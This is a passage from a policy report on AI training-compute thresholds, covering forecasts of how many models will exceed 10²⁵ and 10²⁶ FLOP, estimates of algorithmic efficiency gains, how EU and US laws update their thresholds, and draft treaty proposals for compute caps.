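Most of this growth comes from spending. Each year, chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold and the cost of training grows 3.5-fold, which together multiply training compute by roughly 5. Costs cannot rise like that indefinitely, because five years at that rate would make a training run about 500 times more expensive, but Epoch AI expects the trend to last through 2030. The largest publicly known runs have grown slowly of late. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In its summary of key findings, which links to data from July 2026, the largest known run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger ones may well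 exist, since many developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their training compute.

### How many models a fixed trigger covers

The thresholds that matter most in practice are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, because European and American rules have used them. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the total must now be higher. Few of its compute figures come directly from developers. For many models, Epoch AI estimated compute from scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

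Two forecasts from 2025 suggest how quickly the number of models above a fixed threshold will rise. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumes that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as they were in the past. In its middle scenario, the most expensive computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Investment levels off at $30 billion in the low scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the high one.

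In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) start from the world's total AI compute. They expect it to grow by a factor of 4.1 each year, a weighted average of one detailed forecast (3.4) and the historical rate (6.3). They assume that developers will spend 30 to 40% of it on training models for release. They then divide this share among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of training compute.

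| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |

Epoch AI's low and high figures are scenarios, while Kumar and Manning's are the ends of a 90% interval. The forecasts agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database leaves out many smaller models. At least 324 models exceeded 10²³ FLOP when Epoch AI made its forecast, and only 156 of them counted as notable. As a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier, forecasts based on notable models will miss more of the models it covers.

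According to Kumar and Manning, only two publicly available models had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in April 2025. An office that could examine two models thoroughly would need a much larger staff to examine 81. Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. In their middle forecast, this threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with hardly any growth.

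### The same capability for less compute

If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today, and developers need g times less compute for it each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀ g years. If g is 6, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year from now and 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years from now, by which point thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP would both miss it.

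Estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the older standard figure of about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a newer estimate of 6, with a range of 1 to 50. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, offers a best guess of 10 and an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The highest figures, 16 to 60, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours strict international limits on AI.

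| g | Source | Time for a tenfold fall | Fall over five years | FLOP needed after five years, from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 243-fold | 4 × 10²³ |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 7,776-fold | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1 year | 100,000-fold | 10²¹ |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | About 1 million-fold | 10²⁰ |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | About 780 million-fold | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

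These quantities are easier to picture as chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 running for a week at its rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 530,000 chips a week. After five years at a g of 3, the same capability would take 2,200 chips, which is still a large and visible installation. At a g of 6, it would take 68 chips, which would fit in a small room.

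At 16 times a year, a single chip could do the job in half a week, and at 60 times a year, in seven minutes. These two results are hard to believe because they extend a rate that MIRI measured over about two years to a much longer period, and MIRI's forecast covers only the following year. But even at 3 times a year, the lowest rate in the table, a cap reviewed every five years would be more than two hundred times too lenient by the time of its review.

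### How researchers estimate the rate

#### Three times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and D is the amount of text it was trained on. The other letters are constants, with E the error that would remain however large the model. To represent progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of release, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more training text. They fitted this equation to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year.

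This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The fitted equation also assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good at any given date. The Epoch AI newsletter's author made the same assumption in an earlier paper, and the newsletter reports a critic's calculation that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper estimated.

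The figure looks solid partly because other estimates are similar, but one of them measures a different quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists the figure beside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of 3. The estimate of 3 is based on the falling price of using models rather than the compute needed to train them.

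#### Six times a year

Benchmarks pose a problem for anyone studying a long period, because models soon get nearly every question right. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F in this way:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, so that only compute varies. Three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

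The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives an annual fall by a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate uses only twelve models from one company, which is weak evidence for a number that could be used to decide how often a treaty needs revising.

The equation is still useful because it separates the two kinds of progress. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units of capability a year. Better methods add about 0.30 a year. The total is close to the frontier's actual advance of 0.55 units a year. On these figures, a cap that stopped training runs from growing would roughly halve the pace of progress for developers who obeyed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 and its GPT-5 of 2025 are 1.05 units apart on this scale, so a developer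 held at a fixed amount of compute would still gain that much in about three and a half years.

#### Sixteen to sixty times a year

The MIRI estimate uses a simpler method. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, the author identified the first model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the annual fall in the compute needed. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each level was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

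Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The implausible highest figure comes from a level that Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute, about a week before an Anthropic model reached it with far less. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that Grok 3 and one large Llama model accounted for the whole result. The author removed both and got estimates of 44 and 16 times a year, and the critic withdrew that objection. Other problems remain. Underestimating a model's compute creates a false record and steepens the trend line. Developers of newer models have also had more opportunity to train for the particular tests in the index.

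As a check, the author compared two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second came seven and a half months after the first and did better with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year. But the author hand-picked this pair, and the paper's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

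#### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. MIRI measured catch-up, or how soon someone can repeat an achievement with less compute. Followers have advantages over pioneers because they know the goal is reachable, can often copy published methods, and can train their models on a larger model's output. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure the rate of progress at the frontier and tried to exclude models trained on a larger model's output. In an appendix, they used a method close to MIRI's and got a median of about 10.

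Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also depend on the level of performance used for comparison. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes this point about an earlier study, which found that newer image-recognition programs could match a well-known early one with 44 times less compute. If researchers choose an easy level, older methods could have reached it with slightly more compute, so progress looks slow. If they choose a hard one, older methods might not have reached it with any amount of compute, and nearly all the progress seems to come from better algorithms.

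Catch-up is the more relevant quantity for a treaty if governments fear that a dangerous capability will spread widely. A g of about 10 is a reasonable planning figure, as long as nobody treats it as a measurement.

All of these figures describe a world without a cap, and there are two reasons to think a cap would slow efficiency gains. First, some gains may depend on training runs getting larger. The Epoch AI newsletter describes experiments in which a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If many improvements pay off only as training runs grow, a cap would stop the part of measured progress that comes from that growth. Second, a worldwide cap would leave smaller models without ever-larger ones to learn from. An enforced cap would therefore probably weaken more slowly than the table suggests. A reporting trigger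 would not slow progress in these ways, because developers can keep training larger models as long as they report them.

### Is training compute becoming an outdated measure?

Governments could account for better algorithms by lowering the compute limit. But some newer ways of improving a model weaken the link between training compute and capability, so a lower limit may not be enough.

After pre-training, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process strengthens whatever worked. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total and rarely much more. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. MIRI's author thinks the later stages still use less than 10% as much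 compute as pre-training in the great majority of models, but names Grok 4 as one that used a lot. A rule that counts only pre-training would miss this compute, but including it would mean relying on companies' records, since Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

These later stages can improve a model substantially even when they use little compute. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the gain can match that from 5 to 20 times as much training compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the higher threshold.

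Reasoning models also use far more compute each time they answer a question, which a limit on training compute does not count. MIRI's author compared models at their most thorough setting, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is compute that the user pays for later. The author thinks this extra cost hardly matters for catastrophic misuse because it is small. In one experiment, getting a language model to produce a working cyberattack cost about $24. The critic agreed about very dangerous tasks of that kind but thought cost would still matter for the most demanding commercial work. The author has the better case on what a safety limit should catch, because an attacker who can afford the answers gains a lot from a small model that thinks for longer.

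Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", is even harder to handle. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If a developer could do as well with a 10²⁶ FLOP teacher, the student would need only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would fall below both usual thresholds. Governments could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then they would have to decide how to treat a student trained on answers from someone else's public chatbot.

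GPT-5 reportedly took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, although the company has published neither figure. Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. If the reports are right, any compute threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one, and no other threshold could have covered only the stronger one.

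Small specialised models are a separate worry. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that FLOP thresholds have no basis in technical reality, because a small model with the right data can beat a large one. In their main example, a program for identifying objects in images scored 81.7 on a standard test, against 73.4 for a general model with about 18 times as many parameters. This evidence does not fully support their claim, because success at one task does not show that small models are as broadly capable as large ones. Much of the evidence also concerns model size or the compute needed to process a single image, not training compute.

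Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more for them. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover many harmless models. Raising or lowering the general limit would not fix this, so governments worried about such tools need a rule based on what a model is for.

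Training compute is therefore a worse measure of capability than it was in 2023, but it is not yet useless. Among models built with similar methods, those with more training compute are still generally more capable. Compute is least reliable for comparing models from different years, or models that developers finished in different ways, and applying a fixed treaty limit would constantly require such comparisons.

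### Should the number go down or up?

Improving efficiency is the obvious reason to lower a compute threshold. If the threshold is supposed to mark a fixed level of capability, it should be divided each year by g, the factor by which efficiency improves annually. If g is 6, a threshold of 10²⁶ should fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ in the first year.

Heim and Koessler regard this rate as the fastest that a threshold might need to fall, because danger depends on more than capability. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. The number of people who want to misuse a model may rise or fall, and institutions may get better at coping with the results. A capability that alarms governments one year could be manageable three years later. Governments also chose the present thresholds as a precaution, when nobody was sure which models were dangerous. If the models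 just above a threshold turn out to be harmless, there is a good case for raising it.

Raising a threshold also reduces the regulatory burden on smaller developers and the workload of the officials who supervise them. As chips get cheaper, universities and start-ups can afford training runs that once only the largest companies could pay for, and a fixed threshold begins to cover them. Epoch AI concludes from its forecasts that governments must either prepare for a large number of models or raise their thresholds. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a government raising its threshold for this reason accepts more risk in return for less work, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces an equally capable model whatever the chips cost. The United States made much the same trade when it raised its computer export limit.

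A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady, but it would quickly move away from the compute needed to reach any fixed level of dangerous capability. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and grows fivefold each year. After two years it would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce a given capability falls sixfold each year (g = 6), developers could by then match the original 10²⁶ FLOP model with 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 900 times less than the new threshold.

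Whether a compute limit should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to prevent. Officials who fear surprises from models more powerful than any before should raise it as frontier models use more compute. If they fear one particular capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, they should keep lowering the limit as efficiency gains reduce the compute needed, until defences catch up. The parties to the Montreal Protocol shared one aim, but parties to an AI treaty would first have to agree on which of these fears the limit is meant to address, and they might have to argue about it again at every review.

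### Does a first filter need to be accurate?

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to identify models worth examining more closely. Heim and Koessler argue this in reply to Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who warned in 2024 that such thresholds could soon become obsolete. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but note that a developer can calculate it cheaply before training begins and the company renting out the chips can check it. Tests of a model's capabilities are expensive, disputed and possible only once there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler therefore think governments should use compute to decide which models to examine, then choose safeguards based on the results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise considers compute most useful as an initial measure. American environmental regulators similarly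 check whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level before they begin a full study of the risk.

When a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer does some unnecessary tests, and officials can then lift the extra duties. But nobody examines a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so later stages of review cannot correct the mistake. Better algorithms make this second error more common. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for improvements to models after pre-training, but if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, that alone would use up the margin in 15 months. They also think American officials should check at least every couple of months whether their threshold needs changing.

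Heim and Koessler generally oppose letting compute alone decide what a developer must do. A cap does this, because it bans training above the limit instead of requiring the developer to pass an examination. Heim and Koessler make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few rich companies would ever reach them. A fixed cap might meet that condition when governments agree on it, but on Epoch AI's middle forecast, developers will have trained more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 if nothing stops them.

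## How have AI laws provided for updating their compute thresholds?

The compute thresholds that apply to AI developers today are in domestic and EU laws, not treaties. The European Union uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and American lawmakers have mostly used 10²⁶. All are reporting triggers, not caps. They should be much easier to revise than a treaty, because a single legislature or agency can do it and no country has to ratify the change. Yet by April 2026, more than two years after negotiators chose the European threshold, the European Commission had not committed to changing it. In the United States, a new president revoked the federal threshold before anyone had revised it.

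### How the EU can change its number

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 51, a model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to test, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to qualify.

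Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission can correct mistakes one model at a time. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. This is often before training ends, because companies plan in advance how much compute they will use. The developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

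The Commission changes the number itself through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament can object by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a vote of at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither body objects, the new number applies in every member state. This resembles the tacit acceptance used in shipping law, with an even shorter wait.

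The Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for checking whether an update is needed. It also doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for updating, which suggests lowering the threshold, but it defines the covered models by comparison with the most advanced ones, which suggests raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

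### What the Commission has done

In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on an update to the threshold at the 18 September meeting of the European AI Board, their joint advisory body. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, supported a revision and also wanted a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has one, so presumably they wanted something easier to use.

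Nine months later, the Commission had still made no commitment, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and governments were still asking for an update, and tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. The Commission was also due to gain the power to enforce the rules in August 2026.

The procedure cannot explain the delay, because during much of the same period the EU amended the AI Act itself, a harder process. The Commission proposed a package of simplifying amendments in November 2025, and it took effect just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026. According to the summary published with the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the package postpones duties for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies.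 The compute threshold is not among these main changes. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification plans.

Lawmakers also set the Commission a deadline in the package. A new clause requires it to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which duties for certain high-risk systems may be limited. Article 51, as passed in 2024, sets no such deadline.

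The Commission has raised a less important threshold quickly. In April 2025 it suggested treating models trained with more than 10²² FLOP as general-purpose models, and in its guidelines that July it raised the figure to 10²³. The guidelines are not binding, so the draft figure was easy to change. The threshold in Article 51 determines which companies have to carry out expensive safety work, so changing it matters far more to them.

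The delay has probably cost some developers money. In late 2026, a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP is far behind the frontier, so the presumption that it matches the most advanced models is usually false. France and Germany therefore had a good argument based on the Act's own definition.

The safety argument is less clear. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the lowest of the usual estimates. Then a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 would be about as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier, more than ten times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. If a model that capable would have worried the negotiators in 2023, keeping the threshold unchanged still makes sense, unless experience has shown such models to be harmless or society has learned to cope with them.

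### The American thresholds

#### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, which was low enough to cover some specialised tools.

The order also covered groups of linked machines in one data centre that could together perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that theoretical speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. The government could therefore learn about such a cluster before anyone used it for a run that large.

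These numbers applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, which the Secretary was then supposed to update regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed reporting rule that kept the 10²⁶ figure, but it never finished the rule. An executive order is easy to update, but the next president can revoke it just as easily, as President Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025. By then, no more than two publicly available models had passed the threshold.

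In laws passed in 2025, state legislators kept the training threshold that Biden's order had set as a stopgap in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high training thresholds in American bills to that order, and notes that legislators often add a test based on revenue or the cost of computing.

#### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update the bill's compute threshold every year from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

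The state's next law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The total includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by leaving those stages out of the count. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called the threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

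SB 53 has a review clause, though a weaker one than SB 1047 had. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards. But the department only makes recommendations, and the legislature has to pass a new law to change the threshold.

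New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version's threshold combined 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some smaller models distilled from larger ones, if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, including the revenue test of $500 million. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

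Illinois followed in early 2026 with SB 315. Amodei lists all three laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. He explains that rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the most serious ones while creating pointless work. On this view, a disclosure law lets governments gather evidence for stricter rules later. It also makes a badly chosen threshold less harmful, because a company that is wrongly covered mostly has to publish documents.

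#### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would require audits and assessments that depend on a company's revenue and resources. It would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

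In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, described it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, with a licensing scheme for companies whose revenue and AI spending are very large. He objected that it would permanently override the states' laws. That would also affect revision, because California could no longer pass a better threshold, as it can now, if Congress or a federal agency let one go out of date.

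Thresholds based on money avoid the problem of better algorithms, because a company's revenue doesn't depend on how many operations it used in training. However, thezvi pointed out that a separate bill, which would require AI companies to be able to shut their models down, measured a model's past revenue. A new model has none, so the rule would not cover it at release, when nobody yet knows how dangerous it is.

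Federal officials have also tried defining covered models by their capabilities. In August 2026, the Trump administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress says the framework covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", which is almost the same idea as in the EU Act. If "today's" means August 2026, more and more models will qualify as other developers catch up. If it means the date when a model is assessed, the framework will always cover only the leading models, however dangerous the models just behind them become.

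| Law or proposal | Number | Who may change it | When | Has it changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary" | Not by April 2026 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | The Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, as needed | No; revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | The legislature, after a department's recommendation | Yearly review | First recommendations due by January 2027 |
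| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue | The legislature | Whenever it passes a new law | In force from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Revenue and spending levels for licensing | The regulator, on one reading of the bill | Disputed | Not yet law |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus revenue or spending | Left open; an agency would review it | At least yearly | Not yet law |

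### The dispute over 10²⁵

The last row of the table is probably the source of a public argument in late November 2026. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal rules cover any company that develops models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic added that the compute needed for a dangerous model might fall, and that lawmakers might eventually want a threshold based on capabilities.

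In September, a draft bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices reached the press. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei published an essay that Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises five principles that he wanted Congress to adopt for companies at or near the frontier:

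- Developers assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it.
- Government bodies or approved outsiders test and audit the models.
- Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models meet safety standards that depend on their capabilities, and officials can stop training or release if they do not.

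Only the last of these principles depends on a capability threshold, and none, as summarised, includes a compute figure. But a duty that begins when training starts would still need to be based on a quantity the developer knows beforehand, such as planned compute.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP the same day. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* paraphrases his remarks without naming the proposal, but Anthropic's framework has the same threshold. Sacks said that the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more, so the rule would also cover less capable models, and small companies and independent developers would find its costs harder to bear than large laboratories would.

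Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which he had made a similar complaint. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for evaluators "to police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He suspected they wanted rules that would protect their own position.

Sacks's comparison is plausible. The largest training run with a public estimate used about half of his 10²⁷ FLOP, and there may be larger ones. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run becomes a hundred times bigger in about 2.9 years (ln 100/ln 5), roughly the time since EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵. So he was right that 10²⁵ FLOP no longer marks the frontier.

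His point about small companies is much weaker if he meant Anthropic's published framework. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, earns $40 million and spends $200 million on research would be exempt. The framework would cover a company with $600 million in AI revenue and a model one-fiftieth the size of the largest, and that company might reasonably complain. The financial tests could also exempt a developer that should be covered. A new laboratory with no revenue and a research budget of $900 million would be exempt even if it trained one of the most capable models.

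The two sides also disagree about the threshold's purpose. Sacks compares 10²⁵ FLOP with today's largest models, so he wants it to identify the leaders. Anthropic bases its proposal on the compute that a dangerous model might need. A yearly review would not resolve this disagreement unless Congress first decided which comparison the agency should make.

Congress may have to decide fairly soon. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely.

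### Why one body acting alone still delays

Legal certainty is one reason for delay. A company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to hire evaluators and write its safety documents months in advance. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10²⁶ before the release, some of that work becomes unnecessary. If a government lowers its threshold, it has to decide what to do about models already on the market, including downloadable ones, since a developer cannot recall every copy. Officials therefore need transition rules as well as a new threshold, as the OPCW's staff found after the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its schedules. Bertuzzi presented the European threshold as a test of how rules can be both adaptable and predictable.

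Governments also face pressure both to raise and to lower thresholds. France and Germany asked the Commission for a higher number, while Anthropic wants an American threshold one-tenth of California's. Any change an official proposes will displease someone, while keeping the old number requires no explanation. The people who would benefit from a revision are often less organised than those it would burden. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California in 2025 that lawmakers would probably leave updating mechanisms out of AI legislation unless influential people argued for them. It said a threshold could come to cover models that had proved harmless or miss cheaper ones that deserved attention, and that one threshold could plausibly do both.

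Giving a regulator the power to update thresholds can itself create opposition. The first analysis thezvi saw of the FRONTIER Act bill came from someone who had consulted an AI model. This person accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI, but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. thezvi replied that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government later decides. He is right, but a developer just below a threshold still has good reason to ask who may move it and on what evidence. In its framework, Anthropic asks for procedural and judicial safeguards on the agency's discretion for similar reasons. These make abuse less likely but slow revision.

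Evidence about training compute is often poor. Many developers do not publish their figures, and they may find the compute hard to count. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that a model's design and training methods can greatly raise or lower the total. In Europe, the total is also meant to include the compute used to generate artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be slightly above the 10²⁵ threshold.

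A reporting threshold also produces evidence mainly about the models above it. Officials can learn from reports that some covered models are harmless, which supports raising the threshold. To justify lowering it, they need information about models that nobody had to report. The Commission can get some of this information, because most developers of general-purpose models must record their training compute and supply it on request, but developers of free, open-source models below the threshold are exempt. California's Department of Technology must advise on whether 10²⁶ is still the right threshold, but it has less information because SB 53 requires no reports on models trained with less compute.

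## How could an AI treaty keep its limits current?

No government has signed a treaty that limits training compute, but researchers have published draft texts and outlines, and several include a procedure for changing the limit. The most detailed would let an international official lower the limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. A limit that falls automatically, with a yearly correction by experts, seems the most likely of the available designs to keep up with better algorithms. This design depends on someone measuring how fast algorithms improve, which developers have good reasons to hide.

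### What researchers have proposed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early proposal to ban the development of AI systems above an agreed compute threshold and start negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban. The fullest text since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team with 15 articles and commentary. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility.

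These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues call the numbers their best guesses and provide four ways to revisit them:

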